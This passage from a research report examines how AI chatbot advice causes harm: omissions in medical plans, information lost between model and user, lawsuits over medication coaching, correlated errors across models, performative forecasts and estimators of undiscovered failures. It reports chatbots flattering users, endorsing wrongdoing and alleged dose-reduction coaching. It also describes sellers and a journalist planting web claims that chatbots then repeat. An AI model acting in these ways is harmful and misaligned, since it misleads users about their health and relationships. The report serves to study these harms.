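The doctors had no reason at first to suspect bromide, since the man had not reported taking any medicines or supplements. But the hospital's standard chloride test also reacts to large amounts of bromide, so his chloride level appeared far too high even though he had been avoiding chloride. This result helped the doctors and a poison control service identify the cause. He mentioned ChatGPT only once he was getting better. If he had not, the hospital would have recorded a bromide poisoning without linking it to AI.

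The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. They think it probably suggested bromide as a chloride substitute for a purpose other than eating, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the patient's account plausible, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT recommended eating bromide.

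A chemist might mark that answer correct, because bromide does replace chloride in some uses. It becomes dangerous only when the reader has food in mind. IBM's entry on incomplete advice describes this kind of failure in enough detail to write a test for it. The test would give a model ambiguous questions and check whether it asks how the answer will be used, since more chemistry questions would not have revealed the failure.

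OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms, which tell users not to rely on its output as their only source, according to *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, and none made the same mistake. The case had been in the news for over a year by then, and the models may have learned about it from the coverage, so their success is weak evidence of how they would handle another strange substitution. Illingworth still worried about what the answers left out.

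### Harm from what the advice leaves out

Omissions are hard to grade because the grader has to know what should have been there. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) therefore listed the possible actions before grading any answers. They took real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked specialists for advice, changed details to protect the patients, and kept 100 cases from ten specialties. For each case, they asked eight AI models for good and bad recommendations. After removing duplicates and checking the rest, they had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up.

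Three doctors independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed.

In the latest version of the study, the main comparison covers 20 general models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools did best. The researchers also scored a plan to do nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems.

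Grading can miss omissions if it only checks whether the statements in an answer are correct. That measures *precision*, *P*, the share of a system's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate. *Recall*, *R*, is the share of the necessary actions that the system recommended, and nearly all the systems did worse on *R* than on *P*. Both measures give more weight to serious errors, and the overall score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). If everything in a plan is right but half of what the patient needs is missing, then *P* = 1, *R* = 0.5 and the score is 0.67.

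The severe-harm rates assume that someone follows the answer as if it were complete. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might take for granted. These factors push the rates up. But the list of actions came from eight AI models, so it might leave out anything they all overlooked.

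These were doctors' questions, and patients ask different ones. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. These rates aren't comparable to those for doctors' questions, because "unsafe" and "potential for severe harm" are different standards.

A model's omissions can also vary a great deal with the subject, which an average over all subjects would hide. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omission harm from 0 to 4 (worst). GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several emergency scenarios but 4 on a scenario about harm reduction (making a risky activity safer for someone who will do it anyway).

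Doctors have long recognised errors of omission, but testing an AI system with exam questions or lists of dangerous requests doesn't show whether its plan for a patient is missing a blood test.

Wu and colleagues then ran a randomised study of 101 American doctors, who worked on the same cases with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4 or with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans. But doctors who used the model often left out its good recommendations, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had included every useful suggestion GPT-5.4 gave them, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's own.

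### What gets lost between a model and its user

More information is lost when the user has no medical training. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* found that models alone identified relevant conditions far more often than people did with the models' help (Section 1). The study also measured where the information was lost.

Each participant read a scenario, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache, and acted as the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses for each of the three models and 600 from a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

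The table gives the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Model | Model given the full scenario | Mentioned during the conversation | In the person's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points before the model named a relevant condition, and by at least 31 more between the conversation and the person's answer. The first drop occurred partly because people described their symptoms incompletely. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more.

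The later loss occurred when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were right. People's final lists were right 38.7% of the time, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. A grader who saw the correct condition in the conversation would have given the model credit, even though the person chose the wrong one.

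Tests without real users missed these losses. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When another AI model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but its success on a given scenario was unrelated to how real people did on it. Simulated patients probably describe symptoms more fully and choose among suggestions more sensibly than people do, so testing with them misses much of what goes wrong with real users.

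Newer models may ask better questions, which could reduce the earlier loss, but a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily help people choose among its suggestions.

### When the advice depends on how someone asks

Two participants in the same study described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. A grader who saw only the correct answer would have missed the failure. This pair can't prove that the difference in wording changed the advice, though, because chatbots also vary their answers at random.

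Wu and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They made ten new versions of each of their 100 cases, adding details that specialists agreed should not affect the recommendations, such as an unrelated item of medical history. Every model did worse on these versions. Random variation would have improved some models' scores and lowered others', so the irrelevant details probably affected the advice. The clinical tools' scores fell less than those of the general models.

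Tone and framing also matter because many patients build an assumption into the question. Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* describes 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, collected by Monica Agrawal's team at Duke University. People asked how much of a particular drug to take when the drug itself might have been the wrong choice for their condition. They also made annoyed remarks such as "That's not very helpful", and Agrawal argues that models trained to please may give in. When one user asked how to perform a medical procedure at home, the chatbot warned that only professionals should do it and then gave step-by-step instructions.

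If an AI system recommends the wrong drug but gives the correct dose for it, the advice passes a fact check. To notice that the drug is wrong, a grader needs to know the patient's actual condition, which the conversation may never mention.

Researchers were already testing whether models cope with altered inputs. DecodingTrust, an earlier benchmark that *No-Harm-Jury* discusses, covered several kinds of robustness, including resistance to deliberately misleading examples. Responding to ordinary patients who ramble, guess at a diagnosis or get cross is a different test. None of the three studies here changed only the spelling, so they cannot show how much typing errors alone would change the advice.

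### Advice that an abuser can see

Someone whose former partner has put spyware on their phone might ask a chatbot how to remove it. The standard advice is to delete the program and change the passwords, which is fine if a stranger installed it. But an abusive partner may notice that the spyware has stopped reporting and become violent. Deleting it can also destroy evidence. An abuser who controls the user's accounts may also be able to read the conversation with the chatbot. Safer advice might begin by asking whether the person has another device and who else can get into their accounts.

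NYU Tandon's *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors* reports a study of chatbots' advice to survivors of technology-enabled abuse, which includes spyware, location tracking and control of someone's accounts.

The lists come close to covering this failure in two places. A tester working from the headings on privacy would probably look for information that the AI system leaks, but here the abuser already has access to the phone. The entry on incomplete advice fits better, although a tester would still have to think of a third person watching the user. Finding this failure also depends on who grades the answer. A computer security expert might find the spyware answer technically perfect, while specialists who work with survivors would be more likely to see the danger.

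### Lawsuits over medical advice

Three people or families sued OpenAI over medical advice between July and October 2026. Their allegations describe the conversations from one side.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that GPT-4o's advice kept him from seeking treatment for repeated dizzy spells. According to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026), the lawsuit claims that the model recommended staying at home and limiting his movement. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly said this was probably not dangerous. Soon afterwards he went into hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors reportedly thought his lack of movement had contributed to it. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that ChatGPT allegedly often mixed the advice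 with spiritual guidance. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that explaining people's medical decisions by chatbots alone oversimplifies the problem.

Law360 reports in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* that the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive. She died of a seizure. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, writes that by 2025 she was averaging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT and regarded it as a friend. When she asked ChatGPT whether they could cut her pills without telling the doctor, it reportedly said yes and called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Medical professionals told the *New York Times* that they had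 never heard the term.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that he went into hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting the chatbot.

Winters and Wan's parents both argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, and Rosenthal's suit includes a similar complaint. If the allegations are accurate, these cases resemble the one Shah and Morrin described, since the users came to trust a chatbot over a doctor or in place of one. Court proceedings may bring out full transcripts, which the bromide case lacked. But people sue after serious harm, so even proven cases would not show how often such advice turns out well.

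### Would a book or a search engine have done the same?

People misused medical information long before chatbots existed, and some of the harms in this section would surely have happened without AI. In the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide, bromism may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. Recent cases have come from dietary supplements. Moore and colleagues point out that psychiatrists described a patient's delusion about an "influencing machine" in 1919. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode of psychosis often enter delusional ideas into search engines.

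The Oxford trial offers the most direct comparison. People in the control group, most of whom used a search engine or their own knowledge, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using chatbots. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in deciding what to do, which matters more to a patient, and most people in every group chose wrongly. A web summary of *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* concludes that people are better off with a search or their own judgment. The trial supports that conclusion for identifying the condition, at least with the 2024 models, but not for deciding what to do.

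Wu and colleagues found the opposite with doctors, who did better with AI than with conventional resources. Doctors can describe a case fully and recognise good suggestions, even if they ignore some of them. Whether a chatbot is worse than a search engine therefore depends on the user as well as the model.

In the bromide case, the patient had looked for a way to avoid chloride and found only advice about sodium. If his account is right, ChatGPT then gave him the idea of replacing chloride with bromide. But he was recalling a conversation that no doctor saw, and he might have found the same idea by searching for chemical substitutes.

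Chatbots could plausibly affect delusions differently from books or search engines. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that chatbots amplify delusions because they copy the user's language, produce material tailored to that person and agree with claims without checking them against reality. A book does none of this, and a search engine does much less. The transcript from Shah and Morrin's patient contains all three behaviours. When he later gave the same prompt to a different model, it suggested that he speak to a doctor, so these behaviours may depend on how developers train a model rather than on chatbots as such.

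This explanation is still a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to follow heavy chatbot users and similar people who rely on search engines or online forums, and record who becomes ill and whether the symptoms or the heavy use began first. The published cases do not allow that comparison, because clinicians chose them for the chatbot's involvement.

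## What can go wrong when many people are advised by the same few systems?

Most of the people harmed in the last section's examples had asked a chatbot for help, so a full record of their conversations and what they did next would have revealed the problem. Some harms would not appear in such a record, because they result from many people getting the same advice or affect someone who never used the chatbot.

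### A good tip that 100,000 people follow

Suppose 200,000 people drive into a city each morning, each using one of two identical roads, A or B. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses a traffic game in which a road takes 20 + 80*s* minutes, where *s* is the share of drivers on it. With that formula, if 120,000 drivers use A and 80,000 use B, the trip takes 68 minutes on A and 52 on B. A driver who normally uses A asks a chatbot for the fastest route, switches to B and saves 16 minutes.

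The table shows what happens if many of A's drivers ask the same question on the same morning and follow the same answer.

| Drivers who switch from A to B | Time on A | Time on B | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 min | 52 min | 61.6 min |
| 20,000 | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| 100,000 | 28 min | 92 min | 85.6 min |

If 100,000 people switch, each of them arrives 24 minutes later than usual. The 80,000 who always use B lose 40 minutes, although they never asked for advice. A grader who compared any single answer with the traffic at the time would mark it correct. To get the best result, the chatbot would have to send only one in six of A's drivers to B, which means giving different answers to people who ask the same question.

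This problem arises only where people compete for something limited, such as road space, flats or jobs. Advice to wash a cut with clean water works just as well when a million people follow it.

### Do different chatbots give the same answers?

Drivers who ask ten different chatbots for directions could still end up on the same road if the chatbots all answer alike. NIST's risk list includes "homogenization", but a test that grades answers one at a time can't detect it.

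For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 real queries that had many possible good answers. They chose 100 and asked more than 70 models to answer each one 50 times. A program converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, which the researchers used to score how similar the answers were, with 1 for a perfect match. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, used some of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases.

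Two answers to the same question will always have something in common, though. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity even when the two answers responded to the same prompt with different ideas. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so shared subject matter doesn't explain all of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which suggests that developers and users could reduce the problem without retraining the models.

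Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be. Wenger and Kenett did, in a study cited in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), and found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

The evidence shows that models give similar default answers, mainly in creative writing. It is still conjecture that people who ask them about careers or where to live will make the same choices. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explore a related effect, in which shared AI help may make each person's writing clearer but everyone's writing more alike.

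Chatbots' advice could become even more similar if their sources include other people's recommendations and they favor what is already popular. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models that saw others' recommendations moved further from independent judgment than people had in an earlier experiment with music downloads. On average, the models' shift was about nine times as large as the human shift when the cue was weak and four times as large when it was strong, although GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

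Models do not always converge on the same approach. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents each analyse 20 times whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Codex used as wide a range of methods as human research teams had used on the same data, and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many versions of the analysis. However, these agents could try many approaches in each run, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for advice often wants a single recommendation.

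### Is it worth asking a second chatbot?

A careful user might check an answer with another company's model. This works best if the two models make different mistakes, but Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same ones. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models from different companies.

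Suppose someone asks one AI model a question and then asks another for a second opinion, and each model gets 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%. Both would be right on 64%, so when they agreed, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

Now suppose the two models tend to get the same questions wrong, so that both are wrong on 12% of all questions. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they agree on a wrong answer for 7.2% of all questions and on the right one for 72%. When they agree, they are wrong 9% of the time. Agreement therefore reduces the risk of error from 20% to 9%, but a user who assumed the models' errors were independent would expect 2%. Disagreement is still a valuable warning, because at least one model must be wrong.

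The 12% figure is invented. The leaderboards used exam questions, and some of the shared errors may be faults in the exams. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one, every model chose the same wrong answer, which could mean the answer key was wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions, biases and misconceptions picked up in training as possible reasons why GPT and Claude models shared confident errors, but its sample was only 46 questions. Correlated error is well demonstrated on exams, but its extent in everyday advice is unknown.

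Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants, who never see the conversation between a recruiter and a model. Using real CVs and job descriptions, they had each of 20 employers pick a model at random and interview the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, that figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

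Some of this agreement is desirable, because good judges of the same job would also reject many of the same people. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work by Peng and Garg, who argue that a shared ranking can benefit applicants on average. About the same number get hired, and those with several offers can choose the job they prefer. People whom every model underrates would still be worse off.

### Advice that changes what it predicts

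A prediction is *performative* if making it affects the outcome it predicts. The traffic tip is performative because B stops being the faster road once enough people hear that it is. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the real example of price estimates on the American property site Zillow, which affect what houses sell for.

Developers usually train a predictive model to minimize its average error on data from a fixed source, *D*. If predictions are performative, the model's settings, *θ*, change the data it will be used on, so the source becomes *D*(*θ*). The average error on this new data is called the *performative risk*, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains. It is the expected value of ℓ(*z*; *θ*), the size of the error on a case *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*). A model can predict last year's traffic very well and still have a high performative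 risk.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought reliable economic forecasting was impossible because any influential forecast would change the economy. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that three later scholars replied that if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast will come true even after everyone has heard it. Suppose a chatbot tells drivers that a share *p* of them will use road B, and the share who then use it is 0.9 − 0.8*p*. If it predicts 10%, 82% will use the road, but a prediction of 50% will be exactly right.

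*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that accurate forecasts can be found efficiently even when they influence the events they predict, but adds that such forecasts are not always desirable. If a chatbot told millions of people that their bank was about to fail, they might withdraw their money and cause the failure, which would make the forecast accurate.

Ezaki and colleagues tested a self-defeating forecast on 50 AI agents, each a separate copy of a small GPT model. The agents chose between two roads for 60 rounds. With no traffic report, they swung together from one road to the other, and the typical journey took 96 minutes. A tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before cut this to 64 minutes, because about half the agents followed it. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would probably follow the tip. About 96%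 of the agents took the other road, and the typical journey took 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching.

Two other model families shifted in the same direction without getting stuck on one road. Groups of 20 people given the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split, apparently because their reactions varied enough.

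The agents chose for themselves, so the experiment applies to advice only to the extent that people follow a model's recommendations. If most drivers did, they could lose the variety that protected the human groups, but nobody has tested that. The agents' journeys were shorter when they didn't all get the same message, averaging 65 minutes when five of the 20 got the warning and the rest got the previous day's travel times, compared with 71 minutes when all 20 got the travel times.

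### Sellers who write the sources

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a business can influence their advice by publishing pages for them to find. It can then reach everyone who asks a certain question without dealing with any of them individually.

Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots whether stem cells could help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that the 540 queries produced 5,025 links, and 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments. Many of these businesses made unsupported claims about stem cells. The share of links leading to such businesses was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. These differences suggest that developers can greatly reduce the problem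 through their choice of sources.

Of the links to businesses, 17.3% went to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that is unrelated to stem cells. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. This is plausible, but the links don't prove what the clinics intended. They also don't prove that any patient went to a clinic.

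There is clearer evidence that someone can plant a claim on purpose. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a BBC journalist easily got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot dog eater. It also reports a test by the company Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky shopping sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it.

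Sellers also manipulate ordinary search engines, so these figures don't show that chatbots are worse. To find out, researchers would need to run the same questions through both and record what people do next.

### Harm to people outside the conversation

When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, the model usually gets only one side of the story, though its advice also affects the other person. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

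The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering replies were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, so the user ratings that helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic would not reveal this harm.

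The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may have arisen because criticism made people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The result casts some doubt on how much harm flattery does compared with ordinary, balanced advice, although the study did not measure willingness to apologise.

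In a separate three-week study, people who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The difference was small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

Cheng and colleagues therefore showed an effect on what users intend to do and, to some extent, on what they write. Neither team followed the users' friends and partners, so harm to them is still an inference. The harm could be more direct when a chatbot also writes the user's private messages (Section 9).

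### When shared advice improves decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, including investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and others decided without one.

In one study, a sycophantic chatbot gave users 63% more arguments for the side they leaned toward than against it. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. A more sycophantic version weakened this convergence but still did not push people apart compared with having no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers the team surveyed, 82.3% had expected AI advice to push people further apart. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations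 on questions with a correct answer. People seem to have learned something useful from the advice and partly discounted the flattery.

Advice can improve each person's judgment but make the group's combined judgment worse. Suppose 100 people estimate a company's value, each with a typical error of 10, and their errors are independent. Most of the errors cancel out, so the average has a typical error of 10/√100, or 1. Now suppose a chatbot reduces each person's typical error to 8 but also gives their errors a correlation of 0.25. The typical error of the average becomes √(64 × (0.25 + 0.75/100)), or about 4, so an investor who relies on the average faces a typical error about four times as large as before. These numbers are invented, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not test for this effect. Researchers could look for it by measuring whether people who use the same chatbot make errors in the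 same direction.

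## How many kinds of failure remain undiscovered?

Whether anyone could complete a list of AI failures depends on how finely the list divides them. Two headings, "the user came to believe something false" and "the user did something harmful", cover nearly every case so far, including the bromide and the traffic jam, but they are too broad to be of much use to a tester. A list detailed enough to test from has to specify who is asking, what they are asking about and how they word it, and the number of possible combinations is practically unlimited.

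### Can the list be finished?

Safety engineers have a short list of failure types that looks complete. It comes from STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards in the design of systems such as aircraft. The *STPA Handbook* gives four ways a control action, such as a command to brake, can be unsafe. The action may be missing when needed, do harm when given, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon.

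If advice counts as a control action, all four headings apply to it. The advice may leave out something needed, such as a blood test in a treatment plan. It may cause harm, as when deleting spyware provokes an abuser. It may put steps in the wrong order, such as deleting the spyware before saving the evidence. It may also have someone continue for too long, such as taking ibuprofen for three weeks.

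According to the handbook, whether an action is unsafe depends on its context. An aircraft should brake after landing, but braking during take-off could cause a crash. The four headings guide the analyst's search, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied the same headings to advanced AI and typically found several unsafe versions of each control action.

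The number of undiscovered kinds of failure depends on how specifically each kind is described, as the case of the woman who asked about ibuprofen for her knee shows. Under the broadest heading, her case is one of false belief, and there is nothing left to discover. One level down, it is incomplete advice, which IBM's list already includes. At the next level, the model gives a dose without asking about other medicines, which a tester can turn directly into a test. At a still more specific level, the model gives a dose of ibuprofen to someone who takes an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic. With only 200 common medicines, a list at that level would need 1,313,400 entries to cover every combination of three. Including ten ways of phrasing the question and five kinds of patient would bring the total to more than 65 million. Most of the combinations are probably harmless, but someone would have to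 check which.

Those 65 million entries represent fewer than 65 million separate problems, because a model that always asked what else the person was taking would avoid many of the dangerous ones. A sensible rule is to count two failures as one kind if the same test would reveal both and the same change would fix both. But nobody knows which failures a change will fix until they try it. For example, a model might learn to ask about prescriptions but still overlook herbal supplements, which would mean that what looked like one kind of failure was two.

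Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s. The American government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the risk of a reactor accident by mapping the sequences of events that could lead to one. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that a complete map was "conceptually impossible" in the mathematical sense. They thought the study needed to show with reasonable assurance that it had omitted only small contributions to the risk, and they were not convinced that it had. The study had treated fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people as negligible, and they thought it greatly understated its margins of error.

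Their standard seems better for AI advice than completeness. A list can omit thousands of kinds of failure and still be good enough if together they cause little harm, though even one omission may matter a great deal.

Meeting that standard requires looking for what the list omits, and few tests are designed to do that. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. It classed 170 as tests of known risks with predetermined triggers and 33 as searches for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipated. Another five covered problems that are well documented in other branches of machine learning. Only two were designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen. A high score on the other 208 can't show that the omissions are small. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that a benchmark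 measures how thoroughly an attacker searches a set of harms that developers fixed in advance, so even a thorough search can't reveal a harm outside that set.

### Corbet's butterflies

Statisticians have a way to estimate what a search has missed. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) retells how it began. In the early 1940s, the British naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect to find if he went back. Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once and 74 exactly twice. The prediction for a second trip of the same length was 75 new species.

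A later formula, the Good–Toulmin estimator, gives the same answer. It is the number of species caught once, minus the number caught twice, plus the number caught three times, and so on. Here that is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …, or about 75.

The reasoning is short. Suppose a trip catches *λ* butterflies of some species on average. The chance that the first trip misses the species is e^−*λ*, and the chance that the second finds it is 1 − e^−*λ*. Multiplied together and written as a series, these give

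*λ*e^−*λ* − (*λ*²/2)e^−*λ* + (*λ*³/6)e^−*λ* − …

The terms are the chances of catching that species exactly one, two and three times on one trip. Adding them over all species gives the formula. It requires no information about the species Corbet never saw, because the rare ones he did see provide enough information.

### How likely is the next failure to be new?

Suppose a team reviews conversations with an advisory system and finds 60 failures, which it sorts into 24 kinds. Twelve kinds appear once, five appear twice, and the other seven account for the remaining 38 failures.

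The missing mass, which is the probability that the next failure will be of a kind not yet seen, is about 12/60, or 20%. If we pick one of the 60 failures at random and treat it as the last to arrive, there is a 12 in 60 chance that it is the only one of its kind and so would have been new. In general the estimate is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *n* is the number of failures. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came from work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

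Sixty failures give only a rough estimate. A standard approximation of the standard error is √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁/*n*) + 2*f*₂)/*n*, where *f*₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. Here it gives a 95% range of about 6% to 34%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), in its analysis of facts that rarely appear in training data, uses a margin of error that holds however common or rare the kinds are. With 60 failures, that margin is 67 percentage points either way, which rules out almost nothing. Narrowing it to five points would take more than 10,000 failures.

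Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain that the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a team needs four times as many failures to halve it. They also used a program to search for better formulas. The formulas it found had a mean squared error roughly 80% of Good–Turing's, which makes the typical error about a tenth smaller. A precise estimate still requires more data.

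The missing mass also doesn't account for severity. An unseen 20% made up of slightly clumsy budgeting tips would be of little concern, but even 1% would be alarming if it included advice to stop taking epilepsy medicine. The count of kinds seen once cannot by itself provide the assurance Lewis and colleagues wanted about the missing contributions to risk, because risk depends on severity as well as frequency.

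### How many kinds are there altogether?

The *Chao1* estimator, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984, estimates a minimum for the total number of kinds. It adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already seen, where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. In the example, the estimate is 24 + 12²/(2 × 5), or about 38, so at least 14 kinds are probably still undiscovered.

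If all the kinds were equally common, each appearing *λ* times on average, the number seen once would be *λ* times the number never seen, and the number seen twice would be *λ*/2 times the number seen once. With 12 kinds seen once and 5 seen twice, *λ* is about 0.83, so the number never seen is 12/0.83, or about 14. This result is a minimum because real kinds differ in how common they are, which can only raise the expected number of unseen kinds for the same values of *f*₁ and *f*₂.

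Both estimates depend on how the team sorts its failures. The table applies them to the same 60 failures at four levels of detail.

| How the team sorts the 60 failures | Kinds seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Missing mass | Chao1 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under two broad headings | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| With six of the single cases merged into common kinds | 18 | 6 | 5 | 10% | about 22 |
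| As in the example | 24 | 12 | 5 | 20% | about 38 |
| With every failure as its own kind | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100% | about 1,830 |

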